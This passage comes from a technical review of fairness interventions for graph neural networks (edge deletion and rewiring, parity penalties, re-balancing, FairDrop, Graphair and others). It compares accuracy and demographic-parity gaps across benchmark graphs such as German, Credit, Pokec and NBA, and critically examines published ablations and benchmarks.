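Rebuilding the edges lowered AUC by 4 to 7 points on three of the four graphs, and reduced ΔSP substantially only on German. Across all twelve combinations of graph and network, AUC fell in eleven and ΔSP rose in three. Changing the features did better on both measures on German, Credit and Penn94, but it lowered AUC by 8.5 points on Pokec-z, where ΔSP started at only half a point and had little room to improve.

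The table supports the paper's conclusion that no intervention gives the best trade-off everywhere, but not the remark that EDITS causes large reductions in accuracy for small gains. EDITS raised AUC in five of the nine combinations where it ran, and the largest loss was 3.4 points. It lowered ΔSP in six of the nine.

Merchant and Castillo's starting gaps are also very small. Their GCN had a ΔSP of 5 points on German, compared with 43 for Dong and colleagues' GCN. Merchant and Castillo say a key reason for the difference is that they used splits that preserve the balance of labels and reported the model after a fixed number of epochs instead of the one with the best validation score. A method's apparent benefit depends heavily on how unfair the baseline was.

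### Comparing curves instead of single points

Most tables in this literature give each method one row, at settings its designers chose. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, one method loses 0.9 or 4.4 points of accuracy, depending on the weight of the adversary. When method A is more accurate and method B is fairer, one row for each is not enough to tell which is better, because with a stronger fairness setting A might match B's fairness gap and still be more accurate.

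A trade-off curve plots accuracy against the gap over the full range of settings, so readers can compare methods at the same gap. PostProcess, one of Merchant and Castillo's interventions, makes such a curve easy to trace because it leaves the graph and the network unchanged and only switches a random share γ of the protected group's negative predictions to positive. For GraphSAGE on Credit, ΔSP fell from 4.5 to 2.3 to 0.2 points as AUC fell from 73.7% to 73.1% to 72.5%. Beyond a certain γ, the gap widened again in the other direction while ΔEO rose and AUC kept falling, which a table row for a single tuned setting would not show.

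Comparing methods at the same fairness gap can change how edge changes are judged. With GraphSAGE on German, PFR-A, which rebuilds the edges, and the lighter setting of PostProcess, which relabels at random, both reduced ΔSP from 4.5 to 2.9 points. PFR-A lowered AUC by 2.3 points and PostProcess by 0.3. Random relabelling is an unattractive policy and needs group membership at prediction time, but this result shows that the same reduction in ΔSP was possible with much less loss of accuracy.

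An even cruder reference line, which needs no group labels, comes from replacing a random share t of the plain GCN's predictions with "positive". ΔSP shrinks by the factor 1 − t, and accuracy moves linearly towards that of a classifier that always predicts "positive". On Pokec-z, with Ye and colleagues' figures, halving the gap this way lowers accuracy from 69.6% to 61.8%, so FairGSE, at 70.3% and a smaller gap, is far above the line. On Credit, shrinking ΔSP to FairGSE's 5.1 points by random overwriting instead raises accuracy to 77.2%, two points above FairGSE. FairGSE does better there only on a measure that counts both labels equally, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative users, which is 69% for FairGSE and 56% after overwriting.

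## Ablations and replications: do the edge changes cause the gain?

Comparing a complete method with a plain GNN shows whether the method narrows the gap, but not why. Most of these methods combine edge changes with something else, such as a parity penalty, feature masks or a contrastive loss. An ablation removes one part and keeps the rest. Separating the effect of edge changes from that of one other part takes four versions of the network: with both, with each alone and with neither. Even then, small differences between versions mean little unless the paper also reports how much each version's results vary between runs.

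### SF-GNN: the parity penalty does most of the work

SF-GNN weakens selected within-group edges and adds a parity penalty to the loss. Lu and colleagues removed each in turn, and also ran a control that filters the same number of randomly chosen edges. The last column of the table shows a version that recomputes the mask of marked edges every epoch. They report spreads only for the full model.

| Graph | Measure | Full model | Filter only | Penalty only | Penalty and random edges | Mask recomputed |
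|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | Accuracy | 72.15 ± 4.00 | 70.38 | 72.13 | 72.01 | 70.13 |
| NBA | ΔSP | 2.29 ± 2.16 | 6.54 | 9.20 | 7.43 | 5.89 |
| NBA | ΔEO | 9.10 ± 7.94 | 14.02 | 19.44 | 9.17 | 19.17 |
| German | Accuracy | 70.56 ± 2.81 | 71.28 | 70.24 | 70.40 | 69.60 |
| German | ΔSP | 3.12 ± 3.11 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| German | ΔEO | 6.44 ± 4.48 | 2.61 | 4.62 | 4.22 | 3.39 |
| Credit | Accuracy | 72.51 ± 0.99 | 71.25 | 71.24 | 72.02 | 72.31 |
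| Credit | ΔSP | 1.48 ± 1.27 | 8.91 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Credit | ΔEO | 2.81 ± 1.64 | 17.43 | 1.68 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| Income | Accuracy | 74.58 ± 1.63 | 76.31 | 73.64 | 74.38 | 73.94 |
| Income | ΔSP | 3.38 ± 1.46 | 21.84 | 2.88 | 3.25 | 2.88 |
| Income | ΔEO | 3.06 ± 1.26 | 11.83 | 4.19 | 4.18 | 1.62 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 91.31 ± 0.15 | 91.45 | 91.04 | 91.29 | 91.19 |
| Pokec-n | ΔSP | 1.11 ± 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
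| Pokec-n | ΔEO | 3.26 ± 2.67 | 1.32 | 4.88 | 3.94 | 4.29 |

On German, Credit and Income, the penalty alone gave a lower ΔSP than the full model. The differences are smaller than the full model's variation between runs, so they don't show that the filter either helps or does harm. The full model is slightly more accurate than the penalty-only version on all five graphs, with the largest lead, 1.3 points, on Credit.

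Removing the penalty has a much larger effect. With only the filter, ΔSP is 21.84 points on Income and 8.91 on Credit, wider than the plain GCN's gaps of 14.68 and 3.45. The GCN is also 12 points less accurate on Income, so the wider gap may come from the stronger network that surrounds the filter. The ablation does not include a version of that network with neither filter nor penalty, which would show whether this is the case. On Income, adding the penalty to the filtered network cuts ΔSP by 18.5 points and lowers accuracy by 1.7 points.

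In Lu and colleagues' table, removing the penalty reduced both gaps on Pokec-n and did not increase ΔEO on German, although they write that removing it consistently increases both gaps.

The filter seems to matter only on the NBA graph, where adding it to the penalty lowered ΔSP from 9.20 to 2.29 points. But the test set has perhaps 27 overseas players, so one changed prediction can move ΔSP by almost four points in a single run.

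The version that recomputes the mask gives a rough idea of how much of this is chance. The mask depends on the groups, the degrees and the shared neighbours, none of which change during training. Recomputing it should therefore produce the same mask, so the results should differ from the full model's only by random variation. On NBA, they were 3.6 points worse on ΔSP and 10 points worse on ΔEO.

The filter may well help on NBA, but other results also suggest that the gain is less than the seven points in the table. Marking every within-group edge gave a ΔSP of 4.44 points and marking only those in triangles gave 3.84, although both masks are almost identical to the full one on this dense graph. Most other settings of the full model gave between 4.8 and 9.3 points.

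There is even less evidence that choosing the edges carefully helps. On every graph except NBA, filtering random edges gave a slightly lower ΔSP than the full model, and accuracy stayed within half a point. This is partly because random and targeted choices differ little when nearly all edges are within-group. On Pokec-n, about 95% of randomly chosen edges would join members of the same group. Marking all within-group edges, without the tests for hubs and triangles, also gave a lower ΔSP than the full model on German, Credit and Income.

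Lu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from "targeted structural filtering" together with the training design, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The parity penalty accounts for most of the reduction in ΔSP on Income and Credit, and only the NBA results offer any support for targeting.

### Graphair: what the edge changes cost

Graphair trains a network to produce copies of the graph with changed edges and masked features, while an adversary tries to predict each node's group from these copies. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*, by Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues, tested three claims from the original paper. They confirmed that both the edge changes and the feature masks reduce bias, and that the copies have fairer edges and features than the original graph. They could only partly reproduce the claim that Graphair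 consistently outperforms other methods.

The replication needed help from the original authors, who supplied missing settings, fixed a bug in the code and recommended training for 10,000 epochs on the Pokec graphs instead of the 500 in their paper. The table shows the original results next to those of the replication and its two ablations.

| Graph | Version | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
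| NBA | Original paper | 69.36 ± 0.45 | 2.56 ± 0.41 | 4.64 ± 0.17 |
| NBA | Replication | 68.54 ± 0.40 | 1.31 ± 0.27 | 5.34 ± 0.24 |
| NBA | Without edge changes | 72.68 ± 0.40 | 2.95 ± 1.12 | 9.05 ± 2.53 |
| NBA | Without feature masks | 67.79 ± 0.32 | 10.73 ± 1.12 | 26.79 ± 2.53 |
| Pokec-n | Original paper | 67.43 ± 0.25 | 2.02 ± 0.40 | 1.62 ± 0.47 |
| Pokec-n | Replication | 65.76 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.36 | 0.41 ± 0.42 |
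| Pokec-n | Without edge changes | 67.26 ± 0.16 | 2.11 ± 0.09 | 1.37 ± 0.33 |
| Pokec-n | Without feature masks | 64.61 ± 0.36 | 3.83 ± 0.47 | 3.18 ± 0.27 |
| Pokec-z | Original paper | 68.17 ± 0.08 | 2.10 ± 0.17 | 2.76 ± 0.19 |
| Pokec-z | Replication | 65.22 ± 0.02 | 1.32 ± 0.33 | 2.24 ± 0.35 |
| Pokec-z | Without edge changes | 69.25 ± 0.10 | 6.56 ± 0.74 | 6.73 ± 0.65 |
| Pokec-z | Without feature masks | 57.91 ± 0.13 | 5.19 ± 0.74 | 6.34 ± 0.33 |

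On the Pokec graphs, the replication found smaller gaps than the original paper but also lower accuracy, by 1.7 points on Pokec-n and 3.0 on Pokec-z. Nijdam and colleagues did not rerun the competing methods and used the published figures. Their Pokec-n figures for these methods appear under Pokec-z in the original paper, and vice versa, so one of the two papers has probably swapped the columns.

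The edge changes narrow the gap and lower accuracy on all three graphs. On Pokec-z, ΔSP falls from 6.56 to 1.32 points and accuracy from 69.25% to 65.22%, a loss of about 0.8 points of accuracy for each point of ΔSP removed. The loss is about 1.1 points on Pokec-n and 2.5 on NBA, where accuracy falls by 4.1 points and ΔSP by only 1.6, though ΔEO also falls by 3.7.

By contrast, adding feature masks to a version that already changes the edges narrows both gaps and raises accuracy on every graph, by 7.3 points on Pokec-z. Without the masks, accuracy on that graph is 57.9%, not far above what a classifier would achieve by giving everyone the same label. This may be because, without masks, the augmentation model can hide the groups only by altering edges, so it distorts the graph more.

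On NBA and Pokec-n, masks alone also gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy than edge changes alone. On Pokec-z, edge changes alone gave the smaller ΔSP, but accuracy was 11 points lower.

In their replication, Nijdam and colleagues write that accuracy rose when they removed feature masking, but their table and the explanation that follows concern the edge changes. The original authors had found similar accuracy with and without edge changes. Nijdam and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to longer training, but that can't be the whole reason, because they trained on NBA for 500 epochs and found the largest accuracy loss there.

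### FairGSE: random augmentations instead of learned weights

Ye and colleagues replaced FairGSE's learned edge weights with random augmentations, which delete edges and nodes and mask features, and kept its contrastive loss. In their plots for Credit, performance on ΔSP and ΔEO stayed "relatively strong", but the false positive rate rose sharply. The learned weights therefore don't seem necessary for small gaps, though they may help to keep the false positive rate down. The test compares learned edge changes with random ones, so it doesn't show whether small gaps require changing edges at all.

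A version trained only to maximise structural entropy, without the contrastive loss, improved on the plain GCN in both fairness and false positive rate, but its results were less stable. This is the better evidence that the edge weights themselves have an effect.

Ye and colleagues also fixed the anchor graph, which FairGSE uses to make its predictions, instead of letting it drift slowly towards the learned graph. Fairness became noticeably worse on Credit, while results on the other datasets were similar. But the anchor graph normally drifts so little that fixing it is unlikely to change fairness much. The difference may be chance, since ΔSP for the plain GCN on Credit varied by more than four points between runs.

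### Balancing the training data without touching the edges

A small group contributes little to the training loss, so a network can fit the majority well and the minority badly. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, tested two simple remedies. Both sort the training nodes by group and label together, which gives four combinations for a binary attribute and a binary label:

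- Re-weighting divides each node's loss by the size of its combination, so that all four count equally. It leaves the graph unchanged.
- Over-sampling duplicates nodes from the smaller combinations until all four have the same size. It copies each duplicated node's edges, so the graph gains nodes and edges, but the method does not select edges by whether they cross groups.

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) gives label counts for Credit that illustrate the effect of re-weighting. The larger age group has 21,409 positive nodes and 5,906 negative ones (78% positive), and the smaller group has 1,955 and 730 (73% positive). If the training nodes have the same proportions, re-weighting gives a negative node in the smaller group about 29 times the weight of a positive node in the larger one. Positive nodes then carry half the weight in each group,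 so group membership alone no longer helps to predict the label.

Li and colleagues compared these remedies with EDITS, which changes edges and features before training. They used GraphSAGE as the network and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Graph | Method | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GraphSAGE | 71.76 ± 1.15 | 73.78 ± 1.80 | 28.17 ± 4.99 | 19.40 ± 6.11 |
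| German | EDITS | 71.68 ± 1.25 | 69.76 ± 5.46 | 8.42 ± 7.35 | 5.69 ± 2.16 |
| German | Re-weighting | 70.44 ± 0.87 | 71.86 ± 2.18 | 4.80 ± 4.50 | 2.24 ± 2.64 |
| German | Over-sampling | 70.00 ± 1.72 | 71.73 ± 2.92 | 4.02 ± 3.87 | 2.66 ± 3.30 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 88.61 ± 0.68 | 92.07 ± 0.83 | 3.84 ± 1.15 | 2.64 ± 1.31 |
| Bail | EDITS | 84.42 ± 2.87 | 89.07 ± 2.26 | 3.74 ± 3.54 | 4.46 ± 3.50 |
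| Bail | Re-weighting | 87.20 ± 1.04 | 91.54 ± 0.47 | 0.68 ± 0.59 | 0.98 ± 0.74 |
| Bail | Over-sampling | 89.36 ± 1.13 | 93.37 ± 0.54 | 1.70 ± 1.76 | 1.53 ± 1.01 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 75.82 ± 1.04 | 74.55 ± 0.60 | 15.91 ± 2.83 | 13.45 ± 3.17 |
| Credit | EDITS | 74.13 ± 0.59 | 75.04 ± 0.12 | 11.34 ± 6.36 | 9.38 ± 5.39 |
| Credit | Re-weighting | 75.22 ± 1.36 | 73.38 ± 0.56 | 4.63 ± 1.41 | 2.84 ± 0.99 |
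| Credit | Over-sampling | 79.14 ± 0.77 | 74.76 ± 0.17 | 3.85 ± 2.15 | 2.23 ± 1.13 |

Both remedies gave a lower ΔSP than EDITS on all three graphs, and also a lower one than the three other fair GNNs tested (FairGNN, NIFTY and CAF, which uses counterfactual examples). Re-weighting lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points and has no setting to tune.

Some of this comes from labelling nearly everyone positive. On German, accuracy and F1 imply a false positive rate of about 95% with over-sampling and 83% with re-weighting, against 62% for plain GraphSAGE. On Credit, over-sampling raises the rate from about 43% to 55%. Re-weighting leaves it at about 42%, so its 11-point reduction in ΔSP there does not come from labelling more people positive.

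The method that Li and colleagues propose, FairGB, adds synthetic nodes to the graph, each blending two training nodes and their neighbourhoods, and also weights the loss by how much each combination contributes to the gradients. Their ablation compares the two parts on their own:

| Graph | ΔSP, GraphSAGE | ΔSP, synthetic nodes only | ΔSP, weighting only | ΔSP, FairGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28.17 | 7.14 | 4.10 | 2.19 |
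| Bail | 3.84 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| Credit | 15.91 | 6.84 | 5.76 | 3.32 |

Weighting, which leaves the graph unchanged, gave the smaller gap on all three graphs, though only barely on Bail. The synthetic nodes were more useful for accuracy on Bail, where it rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. FairGB's figure of 3.32 on Credit differs from the 1.61 in Li and colleagues' main comparison, and they do not explain why.

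Balancing did much worse in Sasaki's independent benchmark, where FairGB widened ΔSP on Bail from 8.3 to 10.3 points and lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.7%. Sasaki trained a GCN on 60% of the nodes, while Li and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on 100 labelled nodes. Balancing compensates for scarce data from some groups, so it may help little when data is plentiful.

### Edge changes tested on their own

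FairDrop only deletes edges, so any difference between a GCN with and without it comes from the deletion. Sasaki tested both on nine graphs under the same protocol, along with undersampling, which balances the data by dropping nodes from the larger groups. The table shows GCN results averaged over five runs, with training stopped at the highest validation accuracy. The standard deviations are calculated from Sasaki's reported variances and rounded to whole points. The first two Pokec graphs are the small versions. YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata are graphs of people from public knowledge bases, with occupation as the label.

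| Graph | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, FairDrop | Accuracy, undersampling | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairDrop | ΔSP, undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 3.8 ± 3 | 1.4 ± 2 | 2.2 ± 2 |
| Bail | 91.3 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 8.3 ± 2 | 7.6 ± 1 | 9.9 ± 2 |
| Pokec-n (small) | 66.5 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 7.9 ± 2 | 7.8 ± 4 | 3.7 ± 2 |
| Pokec-z (small) | 68.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 7.1 ± 1 | 10.6 ± 3 | 1.8 ± 1 |
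| Pokec-n | 89.1 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 2.6 ± 2 | 1.6 ± 1 | 2.8 ± 2 |
| Pokec-z | 90.1 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 6.3 ± 2 | 9.8 ± 2 | 4.4 ± 2 |
| YAGO | 69.9 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 24.4 ± 1 | 12.5 ± 10 | 23.6 ± 4 |
| DBpedia | 54.9 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 10.0 ± 12 | 7.1 ± 8 | 11.9 ± 10 |
| Wikidata | 67.1 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 2.0 ± 3 | 2.0 ± 3 | 19.5 ± 2 |

FairDrop lowered ΔSP on six graphs, but usually by less than the variation between runs. It raised ΔSP by about 3.5 points on both versions of Pokec-z. Sasaki concludes that FairDrop and undersampling generally do better on fairness metrics than the other methods, and that FairDrop works well on knowledge graphs.

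However, several of the smallest gaps come from networks that give nearly everyone the same label. On Credit, FairDrop's accuracy of 78.0% and F1 of 87.6% are what a classifier gets by predicting the positive label for everyone, and its AUC is only 53%. (The paper's table appears to have swapped the labels of the F1 and AUC rows.) On the full Pokec-n, FairDrop's average F1 is 63%, with a very large variance. Four runs at 79% and one at zero would produce exactly these figures. F1 is zero only when a classifier correctly identifies no positive nodes, so that run probably labelled everyone negative, which would also explain the lower average accuracy and part of the lower ΔSP.

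The same problem affects the baseline on Wikidata. The plain GCN's accuracy and F1 match those of a classifier that labels everyone a politician, so it has almost no gap. Undersampling produced a network that distinguishes politicians from other people, which raised accuracy by five points and ΔSP to 19.5.

FairDrop's clearest result is on YAGO, where the fairness gap (ΔSP) halved. But accuracy fell by eight points and the gap varied by ten points between runs, so some runs probably kept most of the gap and others lost most of their ability to classify.

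Sasaki also used Shapley values, which divide a total among factors that act together, to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the method, the underlying network and the rule for stopping training. For ΔSP on the knowledge graphs, the method accounts for 48.5% and the stopping rule for 47.4%. On the Pokec graphs, the shares are 84.4% and 14.7%. If the versions in an ablation stop training at different points, differences between them may therefore reflect the stopping point as much as the edges.

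Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, compared methods over three runs, choosing settings by the lowest validation loss. EDITS and FairEdit, the two methods that edit the graph, ran out of memory on the Pokec graphs and on two co-authorship networks. On the three graphs where they ran, they had no consistent advantage over FairVGNN, which masks features and leaves the edges alone:

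| Graph | Method | AUC | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 67.4 ± 3.6 | 32.4 ± 1.9 |
| German | EDITS | 60.0 ± 1.1 | 0.2 ± 1.8 |
| German | FairEdit | 56.3 ± 2.3 | 3.2 ± 3.7 |
| German | FairVGNN | 65.5 ± 3.5 | 3.1 ± 0.3 |
| Credit | GCN | 62.6 ± 0.5 | 20.6 ± 4.3 |
| Credit | EDITS | 61.1 ± 0.4 | 10.7 ± 0.7 |
| Credit | FairEdit | 62.5 ± 0.6 | 2.0 ± 0.2 |
| Credit | FairVGNN | 68.8 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 0.9 |
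| Bail | GCN | 84.6 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 0.1 |
| Bail | EDITS | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 7.4 ± 0.1 |
| Bail | FairEdit | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.5 |
| Bail | FairVGNN | 84.7 ± 2.7 | 6.5 ± 0.5 |

In the benchmark, FairEdit reduced a GCN's ΔSP on Credit by almost 19 points with no loss of AUC, whereas Loveland and colleagues' original paper reported a reduction of only 1.5 points. A handful of edits could hardly have the larger effect in a graph with 200,526 edges, so either the benchmark's implementation makes far more of them or something else in the training differs.

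The same benchmark has a cleaner test of edge weights, on a method that is not a GNN. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks along the edges and ignores the node's features. FairWalk changes only how the walker chooses its next step, giving each group among the neighbours an equal chance. From a node with nine neighbours in its own group and one in the other, the walker crosses to the other group half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

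| Graph | AUC, DeepWalk | AUC, FairWalk | ΔSP, DeepWalk | ΔSP, FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 5.5 ± 1.1 | 0.6 ± 1.9 |
| Pokec-n | 61.9 ± 1.1 | 61.5 ± 0.3 | 5.9 ± 0.9 | 0.3 ± 2.1 |
| German | 56.9 ± 1.8 | 54.1 ± 0.8 | 10.4 ± 1.0 | 3.4 ± 1.0 |
| Credit | 53.6 ± 0.7 | 55.5 ± 0.3 | 6.7 ± 0.3 | 6.2 ± 0.3 |
| Bail | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 6.5 ± 0.2 | 4.7 ± 0.3 |
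| AMiner-S | 73.6 ± 0.4 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 6.8 ± 0.3 | 3.1 ± 0.3 |
| AMiner-L | 82.7 ± 3.3 | 88.7 ± 0.1 | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 4.3 ± 0.2 |

ΔSP fell on all seven graphs. On the Pokec graphs, it nearly vanished, and AUC fell by less than two points. On Bail, ΔSP fell by less than two points, while AUC fell by 15. Changing edge weights can therefore narrow the gap without a penalty or an adversary. But DeepWalk uses only the edges, whereas a GNN also uses features, which can reveal the group even when the edges no longer do.

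*Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) tests how the number of added edges affects a GCN's fairness. Its method, FairGuide, adds edges using community detection as a stand-in for the prediction task. Fairness on Pokec-n and Pokec-z improved as the added edges rose from 0.5% to 3% of the existing edges. This trend is better evidence that the edges cause the gain than a single comparison would be.

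Because so few links are added, their placement matters. Adding 3% more links, all of them between groups, would raise the cross-group share on Pokec only from about 5% to 8%. For two equal groups with ten neighbours per node, this lowers Jiang and colleagues' amplification value from 9.1 to about 8.3, which would barely change the predictions if the links were spread evenly. In FairGuide's ablations, replacing either its community-detection task or its method of sampling new links made the results less fair.

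## Graph and data conditions that decide whether changing edges helps

The same method of changing edges can narrow the gap between groups on one graph and widen it on another. In Sasaki's benchmark, FairDrop halved ΔSP on YAGO and raised it by about 3.5 points on Pokec-z. Some of this difference is due to chance, but much of it depends on the graph. A developer can check the relevant graph properties before changing any edges.

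### Segregated links and scarce cross-group neighbours

If people link almost regardless of group, their edges carry little group information, so deleting edges should do little for fairness. *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues, 2026) tests one edge rule on five graphs with different levels of sensitive homophily, the tendency of people to link within their own group. The rule trains a GNN to predict every label, then deletes every edge between two people of the same group whose predicted labels differ. The paper applies it inside two methods: CAF, which splits each node's vector into a part for the label and a part for the group, and HSCCAF, which adds two loss terms to CAF.

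| Graph | Sensitive homophily, before and after | ΔSP, HSCCAF without deletion | ΔSP, HSCCAF with deletion | ΔSP, CAF without deletion | ΔSP, CAF with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 53% → 49% | 5.1 ± 2.1 | 5.6 ± 1.9 | 6.4 ± 2.5 | 5.5 ± 2.3 |
| NBA | 72% → 59% | 5.3 ± 4.7 | 5.2 ± 3.9 | 8.5 ± 6.4 | 5.2 ± 2.7 |
| German | 80% → 74% | 5.4 ± 2.6 | 2.9 ± 2.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 3.1 |
| Credit | 89% → 86% | 6.9 ± 3.2 | 2.9 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 2.7 | 3.6 ± 2.9 |
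| Pokec-n | 95% → 93% | 1.5 ± 0.7 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.8 |

On Bail, where the edges are almost unrelated to race, deletion made no consistent difference. Credit is the only graph where ΔSP fell by more than a point with both methods. Deletion may help little even when sensitive homophily is high. Pokec-n has the highest level, but deletion lowered ΔSP there by at most 0.2 points, partly because ΔSP was already small.

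The rule was also less precise than its description suggests. On Pokec-n, sensitive homophily fell from 95% to 93%, which required deleting at least 15% of the edges. Label homophily rose only from 75% to 76%, so well over half of the deleted edges must have joined people with the same label. The predicted labels were not accurate enough to identify pairs with different labels.

Structural properties other than homophily also matter. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* generated 1,024 graphs for each of three kinds of network, varying the group sizes and the strength of within-group linking. It found that fairness methods for link prediction are sensitive to other differences between groups, such as how central their members are, even when homophily stays the same.

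The number of cross-group neighbours a person has also depends on their total number of neighbours. The counts below exclude self-edges, but many published averages include them, such as the usual figure of 16.5 for Pokec-n.

| Graph | Neighbours per node | Cross-group neighbours per node |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 15.5 | 0.73 |
| Pokec-z | 18.2 | 0.9 |
| Credit | 94.8 | 3.8 |
| German | 43.5 | 8.5 |
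| NBA | 52.7 | about 15 |
| Bail | 33.0 | 15.8 |

Users in Pokec-n have 0.73 cross-group neighbours on average. Even if cross-group edges were placed at random, nearly half of the users would have none, and any clustering raises that share. Deleting edges cannot give these users a balanced neighbourhood. In NBA, almost everyone has cross-group neighbours to keep, so deletion can work there in principle.

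Averages can hide a large difference between the groups. The edge shares that Qian and colleagues list for Credit imply that a member of the smaller age group has about 30 neighbours in that group and 21 in the other, while a member of the larger group has about 97 in its own group and 2 in the other. The smaller group's neighbourhoods are already fairly mixed, but balancing the larger group's would mean deleting nearly all of its members' edges.

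### Whether the edges add anything to the features

Changing edges makes sense only if the edges are worth keeping. Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing a GCN with an MLP, which uses no edges, on the six most common test graphs. They tuned both networks, chose the final model by the same rule and averaged results over five runs. The table's second and third columns compare label homophily with the level expected from random linking.

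| Graph | Label homophily | Level under random linking | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, MLP | ΔSP, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59% | 58% | 71.4 | 71.5 | 7.3 ± 6.4 | 36.7 ± 11.6 |
| Bail | 78% | 53% | 88.1 | 84.5 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.9 |
| Credit | 74% | 66% | 76.9 | 73.6 | 2.3 ± 4.5 | 11.5 ± 1.6 |
| Pokec-z | 74% | 50% | 65.2 | 69.4 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | 75% | 50% | 67.4 | 70.2 | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 7.8 ± 0.8 |
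| NBA | 40% | 50% | 67.3 | 72.0 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |

German's edges join people with the same label no more often than chance. The GCN gained no accuracy from them, and its fairness gap was five times as large as the MLP's. Bail's edges join people with the same label far more often than chance, but the MLP was still 3.6 points more accurate than the GCN. Those edges repeat information already in the features, and averaging over neighbours blurs the features. On all three social graphs, where the edges are real ties, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

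Qian and colleagues conclude that all six graphs lack meaningful edge information, which is too broad given those gains. They also describe the MLP as clearly fairer on German, Bail and Credit, which is only partly true. The Credit figures are consistent with the MLP labelling everyone positive in four of the five runs, which gives 77.9% accuracy and no gap, and reaching 73.0% accuracy with a ΔSP of 11.3 points in the fifth. The results of that fifth run are almost identical to the GCN's. On German, the MLP's accuracy and F1 imply that it classified about 84% of the bad risks as good, compared with about half for the GCN.

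The result on Bail does not have this flaw, but it depends on the metric. The two networks have almost the same ΔEO (4.4 and 4.3 points). The true rate of positive labels differs by 7.5 points between the racial groups, about the same as the GCN's ΔSP.

The comparison also shows how much of the gap the edges cause. On Pokec-n, the gap is 6.6 points for the MLP and 7.8 for the GCN, so most of it comes from the features. An edge change that only removes the disparity added by message passing can therefore reduce the gap by about one point, though balancing neighbourhoods can also shrink the part that comes from the features.

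### Graphs where neighbours tend to have different labels

In the NBA graph, only 40% of edges join players with the same label. Neighbours still carry information, because a player whose neighbours are mostly highly paid is slightly more likely to be poorly paid. A plain average works badly here because it combines a node's own value with the values of neighbours that tend to have the opposite label.

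The example from the discussion of accuracy loss shows what deleting edges can do here. One feature separates the two labels by one standard deviation, and each neighbour shares the node's label with probability 0.4. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that weights a node's own value separately from its neighbours' average.

| Neighbours left | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy, own value weighted separately |
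|---|---|---|
| 52 | 72% | 79% |
| 17 | 60% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 0 | 69% | 69% |

At δ = 0.4, FairDrop would leave an average NBA player with seventeen neighbours. If a node has five neighbours, their signal exactly cancels its own and the average is useless. Dropping a moderate number of edges can therefore be worse than keeping or deleting all of them, unless the network treats the node's own vector separately, as GraphSAGE does.

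Results on real data are less clear-cut than the illustration. In the experiments by Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, GraphSAGE was barely better than a GCN on NBA, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative nodes) of 65.8% against 65.2%. Their deletion rule raised NBA's label homophily from 40% to 48%. In the illustration this would make the neighbours less informative, but AUC rose by 2.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs. They restrict their method to graphs in which similar nodes link to each other.

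Sasaki tested FairDrop on H2GCN, a network designed for graphs with low label homophily. The effect was as mixed as on a GCN, with ΔSP falling on six of nine graphs and rising on Bail and both large Pokec graphs.

### Test graphs with a known source of bias

Qian and colleagues built seven new test graphs on which edges should improve accuracy and worsen fairness. Two are synthetic, with 5,000 nodes each. The designer splits the nodes into four subgroups by group and label and sets the chance of an edge separately for each pair of subgroups.

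In the first graph, Syn-1, nodes in group 0 with label 0 link to each other with probability 0.8%, and nodes in group 1 with label 1 do so with probability 0.6%. The other two subgroups link internally at 0.4%, and nodes from different subgroups link at 0.2% or less. The GCN classified the two densely linked subgroups with 95% and 92% accuracy, but reached only 79% on nodes in group 1 with label 0. Group 1 therefore received many more false positives than group 0, and ΔSP rose from 1.8 points for an MLP to 11.0 for the GCN. The harm comes from label information being stronger for some subgroups than for others, which a rule that weakens all within-group edges alike does not target.

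Three more graphs are edited versions of German, Bail and Credit. The edited German graph lacks 4,000 of the original's roughly 5,300 edges between members of the larger group with different labels, and has 2,500 new edges between people who share both group and label. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. On Credit, its AUC rose from 67.6% to 91.5%. The text gives 30,000 deleted edges for Credit, but the published edge counts imply 300,000. Edits on this scale required the true labels of the test nodes too, so the new edges contain label information that a bank could not have. These graphs can test whether a method uses a planted signal without the planted bias, but not how it would perform on real credit data.

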